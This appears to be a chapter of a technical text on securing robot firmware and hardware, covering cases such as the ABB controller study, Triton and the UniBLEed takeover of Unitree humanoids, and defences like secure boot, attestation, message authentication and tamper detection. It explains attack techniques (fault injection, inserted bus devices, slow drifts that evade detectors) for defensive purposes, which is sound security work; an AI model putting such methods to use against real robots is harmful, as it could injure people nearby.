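The arm described earlier may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second during teaching. Its controller stores this limit, the calibration factor that converts sensor counts into speed, and the program that displays the speed on the technician's handheld screen. Someone who replaces the firmware can change all three. If the new calibration factor is half the correct one, the arm can move at 500 millimetres per second while the controller calculates 250, passes the speed check and displays 250 on the screen. Comparing these numbers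 would not expose the false calibration, because they all come from the same firmware.

Evidence of the true speed has to come from outside the device. A technician with a stopwatch would find that the arm covers a metre in two seconds instead of four. A second speed sensor connected to another controller provides the same check continuously.

Some limits on robots exist only in code that can be replaced. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao altered the program files of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. This unlocked movements that the manufacturer's firmware had blocked on consumer models such as the G1 AIR humanoid.

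### An industrial robot controller, 2017

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues attacked a real ABB factory arm. They considered changes to the control settings, the calibration, the robot's program, its operating state and the state shown to the operator. Changing the displayed state is dangerous even if the arm works normally, because an operator who believes the motors are off may step within its reach.

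*Rogue Robots*, the companion report by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, attributes the flaws to ordinary problems such as outdated software, obsolete cryptographic libraries and default passwords that owners couldn't change. The team showed that a remote attacker could combine flaws to put small defects into products, damage the robot or injure people. According to the report, manufacturers were moving safety functions from hardwired logic into software, which makes such flaws more serious.

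An attacker first has to reach the controller. A search in March 2017 found 28 industrial robots exposed on the internet, along with 83,673 industrial routers, of which 5,105 required no login. Manufacturers use such routers to maintain robots remotely, but the search couldn't show how many of the exposed routers were connected to robots. ABB responded quickly and began planning improvements to its current products.

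### Triton: malware in the safety controller

The ABB study concerned a robot's main controller. In the same year, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were designed to shut the process down if pressure or temperature became dangerous. The security company FireEye investigated the attack and named the malware Triton.

The attackers had taken over the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. Each controller had a key switch to prevent programming, but someone had left it in the programming position. A flaw in the firmware then gave the malware full access to the controller's memory. With that access, the attackers could have disabled the shutdown functions and caused a dangerous process condition by other means.

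The controllers shut the plant down because, according to FireEye, the program code in their redundant processors no longer matched, which they treated as a fault. This comparison was meant to catch random failures. It exposed the attack, but probably only because the attackers made a mistake. Identical changes in all the processors would have passed the comparison.

Robot safety controllers also receive their programs from a workstation, so they can have the same weakness. On the mobile robot with safety scanners described earlier, default passwords were enough to change the safety program.

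### UniBLEed: a humanoid robot, 2026

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, a report on two ways to take over the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid research robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes the flaws behind them as separate, one reachable over a local network and the other over Bluetooth.

The robot accepted the first setup messages over Bluetooth from any nearby device. Later steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service supplied it to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme then used programming errors in the setup software to gain full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement.

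In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an attacker with this control could disable collision detection and other safety checks. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms). A hacked G1 could also attack another within Bluetooth range, although Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room.

Unitree has fixed part of the problem for certain and the rest probably.

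| Weakness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud service gives out keys without checking ownership | Unitree fixed it in July 2026, but an attacker who already has a robot's key can still use it |
| Flaws in the robot's own firmware | Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack; Laflamme has not checked it |

The Russian magazine Xakep reports that firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 are affected and that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. The cloud fix needed no action from owners, but each owner has to install the new firmware.

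Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 robot flaws (50%) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Of 1,134 flaws assessed in robots, drones and AI software, only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. That partly reflects what researchers look for, since a flaw in a network service is easier to study and publish than one that requires opening an expensive robot.

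### Secure boot, step by step

Secure boot is a start-up procedure in which each stage runs only code with a valid digital signature. The robot maker signs the code with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory.
2. This program reads the maker's public key, or a fingerprint of it, from fuses in the chip. The maker can burn each fuse only once. This is the root key, on which all later checks depend.
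3. The program calculates a hash of the next program, the bootloader. A hash is a short number computed from the whole file, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash.
4. Using the root key, the program checks whether the bootloader's signature matches the hash. If it does, the bootloader runs. Otherwise the processor stops.
5. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the control program.

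A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows why an attacker can't sign altered code. Suppose the maker publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a program whose hash is 4, the maker divides 4⁷ by 33 and uses the remainder, 16, as the signature. The robot divides 16³ by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the program so that its hash is 5, the signature 16 no longer matches. The correct signature would be 14, but calculating it requires the secret 7. Anyone can work out the secret from numbers this small, but a 3,072-bit RSA key uses a number of about 925 digits, and no known method can work out the secret from it on today's computers.

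If a check fails, an arm stays in its safe state, but this lets someone who can corrupt the stored firmware stop production.

The chain of checks also has to include the safety limits. Owners set these for each workplace, so the robot maker can't sign them in advance. If the chain ends at the control program, an attacker can leave every program intact and raise a safety limit from 250 to 2,500 in a settings file. The company that installs the robot could sign the settings with its own key. The robot would have to accept that key for settings but not for programs.

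Encrypted firmware still needs to be signed. *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, reports that Unitree encrypted its updates but attackers could obtain the key material. They could then alter an update and encrypt it again, and the robot would accept it. The record covers all the company's models as of 26 February 2026. With signed updates, the robot stores only the public key, which cannot be used to sign an altered update.

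Secure boot checks code only at start-up. If a robot runs for three months without a restart, an attacker can alter the code in its working memory without triggering a check. Restarting clears the working memory, but the attacker may be able to repeat the attack. Someone with access to the electronics may also be able to make the processor skip a check by disturbing its power supply.

### Blocking old versions

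Suppose version 5 of a robot's firmware has a dangerous flaw and version 6 fixes it. Version 5 still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can install firmware could put it back and use the flaw. To prevent this, the robot stores the lowest version number it may run and accepts new firmware only if

signature valid and version ≥ minimum version.

The version number has to be inside the signed part of the file, or an attacker could relabel version 5 as version 7. The minimum accepted version has to be stored in memory whose value can only increase, such as another row of fuses. With one fuse per step, 32 fuses allow 32 increases over the robot's life, so makers usually raise the minimum only for security fixes.

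The robot should start version 6 and test it before raising the minimum allowed version to 6. If it raised the minimum first and the new version didn't work, it would have no firmware it could run.

Rollback protection stops owners from returning to version 5 if version 6 makes the arm less accurate or doesn't work with an older gripper. Some owners will put off the update for that reason, which leaves the flaw unpatched for longer.

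### Attestation and the fresh challenge

Secure boot runs inside the robot, and nobody outside can tell whether it worked. In attestation, a device sends another party, called the verifier, a signed report of the code it is running. The verifier could be a factory server or the safety controller.

The robot first needs a record that malicious code can't rewrite. A security chip keeps a register *R*, which starts at zero when the power comes on. Before each program runs, the previous one sends its hash to the chip, and the chip updates the register:

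R(new) = H(R(old), H(program)),

where *H* is the hash function. The final value depends on every program and on their order. A malicious program that starts later can add more hashes, but it can't return the register to its earlier value, because nobody knows how to choose an input that produces a given hash.

The verifier first sends a fresh random number *N*, called the challenge. The chip then uses a private key that never leaves it to sign *R* and *N* together. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the report contains the *N* it just sent, and compares *R* with the value expected for approved firmware.

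Without the challenge *N*, an attacker could record one good report, replace the firmware and send the old report every morning. Physical watermarking detects the same kind of replay in sensor readings. With a 128-bit challenge, an attacker who has recorded a billion reports has about a 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ chance of having one that matches the next challenge. An attacker could still forward the challenge to an unmodified robot and return its answer, so each robot needs its own key, and the verifier has to know which key belongs to which robot.

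Alemzadeh and colleagues worried that attestation would take too much of a surgical robot's one-millisecond control cycle. A robot can avoid this by sending its report only at start-up and whenever it is standing still, although these reports would not show changes made in between. The safety controller should keep the drives disabled until it has received a valid report, because the arm will still move if a server only logs a failed attestation.

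### Why signed code can still be dangerous

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but the code may still have flaws. The UniBLEed attack worked by sending messages to Unitree's own programs, which handled them wrongly. Signing those programs would not have prevented the attack, and an attestation report based on start-up hashes would have looked normal, because the attack didn't need to change the files.

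Secure boot still prevents an attacker who gains control for a minute from installing altered firmware that survives restarts. The attacker has to use the flaw again after each restart, and an update that fixes the flaw ends the attack.

A stolen private key is worse, because the attacker can then sign any code and every robot with the matching public key will accept it. This has happened with ordinary computers. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, included Windows drivers signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies.

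Makers can keep the signing key in a device that signs files without revealing the key, and require two employees to approve each signature. They can also put several root keys in the chip, so that an update can cancel a stolen one and switch to the next. With attestation, if the verifier accepts only hashes from a list of approved versions, it will reject malicious firmware even if the signature is valid, provided that the security chip recorded the firmware's hash correctly and the thief can't edit the list.

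The root of trust can have flaws too. Modern Robotics reports that Anthropic's Claude models found one in Caliptra, an open-source design for a security chip. The developers have patched the design, but a maker generally can't correct a mistake in a chip's read-only memory after selling the chip.

Signature methods can also become insecure over time, because a large enough quantum computer could calculate a private RSA key from the public one. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust are especially hard to update. Devices bought without quantum-resistant protection may need new hardware. The warning concerns sensitive government systems, and US agencies see no immediate, widespread threat, according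 to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, but a robot arm installed now may still be working in 2046.

Changing the signature method is complicated. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA requires ML-DSA-87 for these systems. Its signatures are 4,627 bytes long, twelve times as long as those of 3,072-bit RSA, which makes them hard to handle for a start-up program with very little memory. iTnews adds that new results from Anthropic raise theoretical questions about the mathematics behind ML-DSA, although an independent panel found that the results fall far short of breaking the current standards. A robot maker choosing a chip today would benefit from one that supports more than one signature method.

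### Janus: a detector in an isolated part of the processor

An attacker who takes over the control software can usually compromise a detector running alongside it too, which was the main weakness of the RAVEN II detector. *Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, uses a trusted execution environment to protect an attack detector for industrial arms. This is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates so that other software on the same chip can't read or change its memory.

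Such arms often have two levels of control. A high-level controller plans the path and calculates where each joint should be at every moment. A low-level controller adjusts the motor torques to keep the joints there. Janus runs on the low-level controller's chip and uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides a chip into a "normal world" and a "secure world". The control program runs in the normal world and the detector in the secure one.

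Data from the position and current sensors goes first to the secure world, which passes it to the control program. A timer that the control program can't switch off interrupts the program regularly and starts the detector. If the detector finds an attack, it stops the motors until someone restarts the controller.

The detector calculates a residual from the arm's momentum:

r(t) = K · [p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀ(q, q̇)q̇ − g(q) + r) ds].

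Here *q* and *q̇* are the joint positions and speeds, and *p* = M(q)q̇ is the momentum, the arm's inertia multiplied by its speed. τ is the motor torque, *g* is the effect of gravity, and the term with *C* accounts for the forces that moving joints exert on each other. The integral adds up the momentum the arm should have gained since the start. *K* sets how quickly the residual responds.

Imagine a single joint that gravity doesn't affect. A motor torque of 30 newton-metres for half a second should add 15 units of momentum. If the joint gains 20, something else has supplied the other 5, which corresponds to an extra torque of 10 newton-metres. The residual approaches this unexplained torque τ_K according to

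dr/dt = K(τ_K − r).

With *K* = 10 per second, it covers 63% of the distance in a tenth of a second and 95% in three tenths. The method doesn't require measuring acceleration, which is usually noisy when a controller calculates it from position readings.

Momentum alone can't show whether a movement is intended. If malware commands a harmful torque and the arm moves accordingly, the actual torque and motion still fit the momentum equation. The detector therefore needs a reference for the intended movement, and Longari and colleagues use the high-level controller's output.

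### What Janus detected

Longari and colleagues simulated a two-joint arm with one-metre links. They tested 14 alterations of the low-level controller on each of four ten-second paths, for a total of 56 attacks. They compared three versions of the residual, and the one that accumulates over the whole movement did best, detecting 50 attacks. The table gives the results for that version.

| What the attack altered | Detected | Time to detection | Deviation before detection |
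|---|---|---|---|
| Control settings | 13 of 16 | 0.09–9.38 s | 1.3–44 mm |
| Position readings: noise or a sudden offset | 16 of 16 | 0.01–0.04 s | 0.4–2.1 mm |
| Position readings: a gradual drift | 5 of 8 | 0.07–2.35 s | 1.3–49 mm |
| Motor commands: noise | 8 of 8 | 0.08–0.83 s | 1.1–4.8 mm |
| Motor commands: a constant torque | 8 of 8 | 0.13–0.39 s | 11–52 mm |

Janus caught abrupt changes quickly, often before the arm had moved more than a few millimetres. It missed gradual drifts in 14 of 24 tests across all three versions of the residual, and in the worst case the arm ended up 280.8 millimetres off its path without an alarm. As in the earlier residual test, a slow enough drift stays below the threshold.

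Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose little danger of physical damage, though they could still spoil products. That seems too optimistic for a robot working beside people, because an arm that has drifted slowly off its path can still move along the shifted path at full speed, 28 centimetres from where a person expects it.

The thresholds are another weak point. The researchers set them by hand so that no test movement caused a false alarm, and let them rise with time. For the plain residual, the threshold after ten seconds is about 50 times as high as at the start, so an attack late in a movement can produce a much larger residual without raising an alarm. In normal operation of a real six-motor arm, the residual was about a thousand times smaller than the thresholds. This suggests that false alarms would be rare and lower thresholds might be possible, but the researchers didn't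 test attacks on the real arm.

On a development board, one run of the detector took 1.408 milliseconds, including 0.012 milliseconds for switching between the two worlds. That fits easily into the simulation's 10-millisecond cycle. A robot with a one-millisecond cycle would need a faster chip or have to spread each run over several cycles.

Janus depends on the sensors, the actuators and the high-level controller being uncompromised. The "altered position readings" in the table are changes that malware makes after the sensor has delivered a correct value. If a magnet or a radio wave falsifies the value at the sensor, the detector receives false data, and if someone changes the planned path in the high-level controller, the detector compares the arm's motion with the wrong plan. Longari and colleagues suggest protecting the high-level controller with established methods such as trusted computing,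 which includes secure boot and attestation. They also note that known attacks on TrustZone have exploited bugs in the secure world's software, a good reason to keep that software small.

### Write-protection and a separate safety controller

A simpler way to protect firmware is to make it physically impossible to overwrite. Many memory chips have a pin that blocks writing when it is at a certain voltage. If a switch on the circuit board sets this voltage, no software can change the stored code until someone turns the switch, so a remote attacker cannot replace it even with a stolen signing key or a flaw in the code to exploit.

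A write-protect switch has to act on the memory chip directly. If the firmware reads the switch's position and decides whether to allow writing, altered firmware can ignore it. The key switch on the controllers that Triton attacked had this weakness: analysts found that once the malware was in memory, it accepted commands whatever the position of the key. A switch also gives no protection if people leave it in the programming position, so the safety controller should keep the arm from running in automatic mode until the switch is turned back.

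Write-protection slows updates. If a technician needs 15 minutes per robot, updating 200 robots takes 50 hours, and a known flaw may stay unpatched for months. A sensible compromise is to write-protect the bootloader and the safety limits, which rarely change, and to update the rest over the network with signed code. Working memory must stay writable, so neither write-protection nor signing prevents an attack like Triton's.

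A separate safety controller needs extra hardware, which Janus was designed to avoid. But this controller has its own processor, memory and connection to the drive's safe torque off input, so rewriting the motion controller's firmware doesn't change the safety controller's limits. The safety controller also needs its own sensors. If it gets the arm's speed from the motion controller, replaced firmware can send it the same false reading of 250 that it sends to the technician's screen.

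The safety controller's programming connection then becomes the obvious target, as it was in Saudi Arabia. The owner can leave that connection unplugged in a locked cabinet and compare the program's checksum with the one recorded when the robot was installed. Altered firmware can display the old checksum on the controller's screen, so reading it there isn't enough. A signed answer to a fresh challenge is better evidence, but many small safety controllers have no security chip to produce one.

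## Physical access to the electronics: inserted devices, fault injection and tamper detection

Someone who can open a robot can change its behavior without rewriting its firmware. A small circuit board inserted in the cable between the controller and a motor can change commands as they pass, and both devices would still pass attestation because they run approved code. An attacker can also disturb a chip so that it skips one of its own checks. Manufacturers can authenticate the messages on the cables and build enclosures that reveal or respond to an intrusion.

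### A device on the motor cable

In many robots, the motors share one data cable, called a bus. The controller sends a message to one motor, and the motor sends back a short status report. An attacker can cut this cable and insert a device that relays traffic between the halves. The device can forward a command unchanged, drop it, or replace the commanded angle with a different one. If it then returns a normal status report, the controller receives no sign that anything went wrong.

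*Exploring Hardware Vulnerabilities in Robotic Actuators* (Jiménez Naharro, Gómez-Bravo and López de Ahumada Gutiérrez, 2025) presents such a device, built for Dynamixel servos, a popular family of small robot motors. Adding a module is easy because the messages use a public, unencrypted format and the chain of motors is designed to be extended.

Each message ends with a checksum. In a simplified version, the sender adds up the message's bytes and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. A message with the bytes 5, 3, 30 and 100 gets the checksum 138. If interference turns the 100 into 101, the sum no longer matches and the motor rejects the message. But an inserted device that changes the 100 to 200 can also change the checksum to 238, and the motor will accept the message.

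Sensor cables have the same weakness. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) analyzes threats to robots that use a language model for planning. One attacker it considers inserts hardware between a sensor and the robot's computer, and can then alter raw camera images without any access to the robot's software.

### Error-detecting codes and authentication codes

Industrial safety protocols use a stronger checksum called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). A good CRC of *r* bits lets a randomly corrupted message through with probability at most 2⁻ʳ. *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G* (2022) explains that this calculation assumes every bit is equally likely to flip. But the CRC formula is public, so anyone can write a false message and calculate the matching CRC.

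A message authentication code (MAC) also depends on a secret key that only the sender and receiver have:

tag = MAC(key, message).

The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the result differs from the tag it received. If the algorithm is sound, someone without the key can only guess the tag, and one guess at an *n*-bit tag succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

| Check | Random corruption gets through | Deliberate forgery gets through |
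|---|---|---|
| 32-bit CRC | About 1 in 4 billion | Every time |
| 32-bit MAC | About 1 in 4 billion | About 1 in 4 billion per guess |

The required tag length depends on how many guesses the receiver allows. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022) calculated it for a radio link between factory sensors and their controller in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*. Their receiver rejects a device after three bad messages, until someone reconfigures it. Three guesses succeed with a probability of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ for a 16-bit tag and 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a 32-bit tag. The guideline they followed allows at most 1 in 100,000 per minute, which a 32-bit tag easily meets but a 16-bit tag does not.

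The limit on guesses is important because this link can carry about 600 messages a second. Without a lockout, an attacker would need less than two minutes on average to guess a 16-bit tag, and would have a 30% chance of guessing a 32-bit tag within a month. The drawback of the lockout is that three bad messages are enough to stop the robot.

To prevent replay, the sender also has to include a counter in the authenticated part of the message, and the receiver has to reject any counter value it has already accepted.

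### Authentication in safety protocols

Some safety protocols treat the network as a "black channel" and detect its errors only at the two ends. They leave security to other mechanisms, as the OPC Foundation states in its disclaimer. If the only other mechanism is a locked cabinet, a device placed inside it can forge every safety message.

One remedy is to use both codes. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes a portable stop button that uses a MAC to detect manipulation and a CRC to detect random errors. The CRC remains useful because engineers can calculate its failure rate for a safety certificate. Encryption complicates that calculation because a single flipped bit can garble a whole block during decryption, so bit errors are no longer independent. The designers therefore assumed a bit error rate of up to 0.5, at which a received message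 is pure noise, instead of the usual 0.01.

In *Converging Safety and Security*, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026) measured how much delay authentication adds. They built a complete chain from a wireless safety device to a controller and configured it for the security levels in prEN 50742, a draft European standard on protecting machines against corrupted data. Adding a 4-byte message authentication code (MAC) to the radio link raised the average delay from 1.50 to 1.86 milliseconds, and a person walking towards a robot covers about half a millimetre in the extra time.

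The longer messages were a bigger problem. With a 5-millisecond cycle, one radio track could serve eight ordinary devices, four that send safety messages, or two that send authenticated safety messages. A manufacturing cell can have up to 15 such tracks, so authentication would cut its maximum from 60 safety devices to 30. Wired networks usually have more capacity, so the case for leaving their safety messages unauthenticated is rather weak.

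### A genuine message can carry a false reading

A valid tag shows which device sent a reading but doesn't show that the reading is true. If a magnet has shifted a joint sensor's reading, the sensor will still attach a valid tag to the false value.

The sensor itself may also have been altered. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) modified the analogue circuits of 14 sensors, before the stage where the reading is digitised. The sensors behaved normally until they received a particular outside signal, such as a sound, and then failed or reported false values. The trigger worked more than 95% of the time on average. Until then, the sensors' drift, noise and response time differed from those of unmodified ones by less than 5% on average, so they would probably have passed an ordinary acceptance test. Someone could make such a change in the factory or during a repair. The best protection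 is a second sensor of a different type, from a different supplier, provided that the same workshop doesn't service both.

*A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (Oun, Das and colleagues, 2026) moves authentication closer to the measurement by checking the sensor's characteristic voltages and how its output changes over time. These checks can expose a swapped sensor or gradual drift, but interference, vibration, corrosion and heat can cause similar changes.

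### Detecting a foreign module by its delay

The Dynamixel servos can't calculate a MAC, so Jiménez Naharro and colleagues looked for another way to detect their own device. A device that examines each message has to receive all of it before sending it on, and it has to do the same with the reply. If a clean reply takes the time *t*, the controller now waits

t* = t + d₁ + d₂,

where *d₁* and *d₂* are the times needed to resend the command and the reply. Detection is certain if the slowest clean reply still arrives sooner than the fastest relayed one, which means that

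t(max) − t(min) < d₁ + d₂.

In the calibration runs, replies to movement commands took between 991 and 1,036 microseconds, a spread of 45 microseconds. At the bus's speed of one million bits per second, the shortest message lasts about 60 microseconds, so relaying a command and its reply adds at least 120 microseconds. Replies to commands that switch the servo's indicator light on or off had a spread of 158 microseconds, which is too wide to cleanly separate relayed replies from direct ones.

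The researchers then sent 8,000 commands, half of them through the inserted device.

| Command | Relayed commands detected | False alarms without the device |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator light | 100% | 21.4% |
| Movement | 100% | 1.2% |
| Ping (a request for a sign of life) | 100% | 0.25% |

The method is cheap, and it works while the device is only forwarding messages, before it starts to tamper with them. A detector that looks for wrong movements would find nothing at that stage.

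False alarms are still too frequent for direct use. A controller that pings a servo once a second would get one about every seven minutes. Because the device delays every ping, the controller could wait for three slow replies in a row before raising an alarm. If slow replies occur independently when no device is present, this would cut false alarms to about one every two years. They may not be independent, because heat or a low battery could slow many replies in succession.

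Jiménez Naharro and colleagues tested a single servo under normal conditions, not a complete robot. Their method must be calibrated with no inserted device present, because any delay the device adds would be counted as normal. It won't detect a device that adds little delay, or one that answers in the motor's place and imitates its timing. Their design calls for an operator to inspect the robot after an alarm. If people are within reach, the robot should stop before the inspection, because a device that delays one command can change the next.

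### Making a chip skip a step

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a processor so that it makes errors. A processor works in steps set by a clock. In each step, signals travel through the transistors and have to settle before the next tick, when the chip stores the result. If the supply voltage dips for an instant, the transistors slow down and the chip may store an unfinished result. An early clock tick has the same effect, and a pulse of light or an electromagnetic field can disturb the transistors directly.

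Most of these disturbances do nothing or crash the chip, but a well-timed one can make the processor skip an instruction. If that instruction is the one that halts secure boot when a signature is invalid, an altered program can start even though the cryptography is sound.

Programmers can make the chip perform an important check twice. If a disturbance defeats a single check once in 100 attempts, it defeats both checks once in 10,000, provided that the outcomes of the two checks are independent. At one attempt per second, the average time to success rises from under two minutes to nearly three hours. Random delays between the checks make it harder to time the disturbances. Some chips also have glitch detectors, circuits that monitor the supply voltage and halt the processor when the voltage becomes abnormal.

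### The RP2350 challenge

The RP2350, a one-dollar microcontroller from the British computer maker Raspberry Pi, has all of these defences. After launching it in August 2024, the company offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, published in January 2025, reports four successful entries and another attack by Hextree, a security firm it had hired to test the chip.

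| Disturbance or method | What happened | Revised chip |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted supply to the permanent memory | The chip read false security settings and allowed debugging | Fixed |
| Dip in the main supply voltage | The chip skipped an instruction and ran code without checking its signature | Fixed |
| Laser pulse | The chip checked the signature of one piece of data and ran another | Fixed |
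| Electromagnetic pulses | Two skipped instructions left protected memory open | Fixed |
| Imaging with an ion beam | Researchers read the stored bits, merged in pairs | Not fixed |

At their highest sensitivity, the glitch detectors caught many voltage dips, but Hextree found that enough went undetected to make an attack feasible. The detectors missed the laser and electromagnetic pulses entirely because these disturbed only a small part of the chip. The random delays also helped less than intended because an attacker could measure them from outside. Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated its detectors, the difficulty of causing several faults in a row, and the cost of a laser attack. The calculation with 10,000 attempts is therefore optimistic.

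All the winning attacks required physical access to the chip, and the laser attack also required grinding away part of its package. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the challenge used a special circuit board that made the supply and clock lines easier to reach. Reaching them on a robot's crowded board would take more work, but an attacker can practise on an identical robot. One of the winners, Marius Muench, spent several months on his entry, but repeating an attack takes far less time than finding it.

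Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, A4, in July 2025. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the revision prevents every attack in the table except ion-beam imaging. The imaging doesn't show whether one or both bits in a pair are set, so product makers can protect a secret by storing each bit as 01 or 10, which look the same in the image. The start-up program is part of the chip's wiring, so chips sold earlier keep their flaws, although settings on those chips can block some of the attacks.

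A second challenge asked entrants to recover the chip's encryption key from side effects such as its power consumption. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reports that nobody had won after almost six months, and that the company then removed one of the defences to make the challenge easier. This result is mildly encouraging, although a $20,000 prize attracts only limited effort.

The most important lesson for a robot maker is that each robot, and preferably each cable, needs its own key for safety messages. If every robot of a model uses the same key, someone who extracts it from one robot can forge safety messages on all of them. Doebbert and colleagues list a leaked key among the few attacks on their radio link that endanger safety rather than just stop the machine.

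### Seals, meshes and unclonable covers

Engineers distinguish several kinds of protection against opening a device. Tamper evidence is a visible trace of the opening, such as a broken seal. Tamper resistance makes access slow and difficult, for example by embedding a circuit board in hard resin. Tamper detection uses sensors to detect the intrusion as it happens. The device then carries out a tamper response, usually erasing its cryptographic keys.

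A seal is cheap and causes no false alarms, but it works only if someone inspects it and knows what it should look like. It offers little protection on a delivery robot that nobody examines for weeks.

A mesh is a long, thin conductor that winds around the electronics. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone drills through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on securing AI chips, recommends additional sensors to detect lasers, voltage glitches, radiation, temperature and rapid temperature changes. Monitoring temperature is important because chilled memory can hold its contents for a while after losing power, which gives an attacker time to read a key.

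FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys, grades such measures in four levels. The table simplifies its physical requirements.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts and housing |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; opening a cover erases the keys |
| 4 | Detection around the whole device, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against fault injection |

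*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples certified under the previous version of the standard. An Amazon key server at level 3 has a switch that erases the keys when someone removes the cover, and an IBM security card at level 4 is surrounded by a mesh. A hole drilled through the side of an enclosure may miss the switch but should cut the mesh. On a robot, even level 4 protects only what is inside the enclosure, not a motor cable outside it.

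Switches and meshes have to work while the robot is unplugged, so they need a battery, and when it runs out the keys are lost. A physically unclonable function (PUF) can avoid this problem by using the tiny, uncontrollable manufacturing differences between individual chips or covers. In a PUF cover, the device measures the capacitances in the cover's mesh at every start and calculates a key from them. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the device calculates the wrong key and can't decrypt its secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests this approach because it protects a device even when it is switched off.

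Temperature and ageing also change the capacitances, so the calculation has to correct small differences, or the robot won't start in cold weather. The more it corrects, the larger the hole an attacker can drill without changing the key.

### Monitoring an enclosure by radio

A mesh is hard to fit around something as large as a control cabinet. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves reflect off every surface, so a foreign object changes the signal. At each frequency, the system compares the current signal strength *H* with a reference *H₀* recorded when the case was known to be intact:

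d = 1 − 2HH₀/(H² + H₀²).

The result is 0 if the two are equal and 0.2 if one is twice the other. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

The team tested this for ten days on a running server, using a robot to push a needle 1 millimetre thick through holes in the lid, 40 millimetres deep. With the threshold set so that no false alarms occurred, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108. These figures exclude a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly, and objects close to a wall were also harder to detect. A designer would have to place the antennas around the parts that matter most.

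Moving parts inside a device can cause false alarms in radio-based tamper detection. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) used a much narrower band of frequencies, which is easier to license but provides less information. When they switched on a fan inside a computer, 83% of measurements on the intact case gave false alarms. Raising the threshold removed these, but the system then missed a needle inserted into the case 77% of the time. The team then added a panel with adjustable radio reflections and tuned it to cancel the fan's effect. This reduced false alarms to 2.4% and misses to 20%.

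That is a big improvement, but the monitoring would still stop a robot by mistake too often. Even one check a day would cause a false stop about every six weeks. A robot arm also bends its cables, shakes and warms up far more than a desktop computer. Staat and colleagues varied the server's processor temperature by more than 20 °C, but they didn't test the effects of vibration, shocks and humidity during transport. Radio monitoring therefore suits the stationary control cabinet best. For the arm's joints, the robot could measure only when it is parked in a fixed position with the motors off, which is also when the joints are easiest to open.

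### Responding to tampering on a moving robot

A key server can erase its keys as soon as it detects an intrusion because it has nothing else to protect, but a robot may be swinging a heavy part at the time. If the robot erases the key for its safety messages, the drives stop receiving valid messages and shut down when their waiting time expires. With a waiting time of 60 milliseconds, an arm moving at 2 metres per second travels another 12 centimetres before it begins to brake.

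The tamper circuit should therefore erase the keys and, at the same time, trigger the stop directly over its own wire to the drive's safe torque off input. The stop must not depend on a key. Stopping and erasing immediately works for an arm with good brakes, but a drone has to land first and a walking robot has to sit down. They need to keep the keys for their motors and sensors until they are on the ground, but can erase the others immediately. The delay gives an attacker a few more seconds to read the remaining keys, which is a smaller risk than letting the machine fall.

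The robot also has to record the alarm in memory that survives a restart. Otherwise someone can insert a device, wait for the stop, switch the robot off and on again, and carry on.

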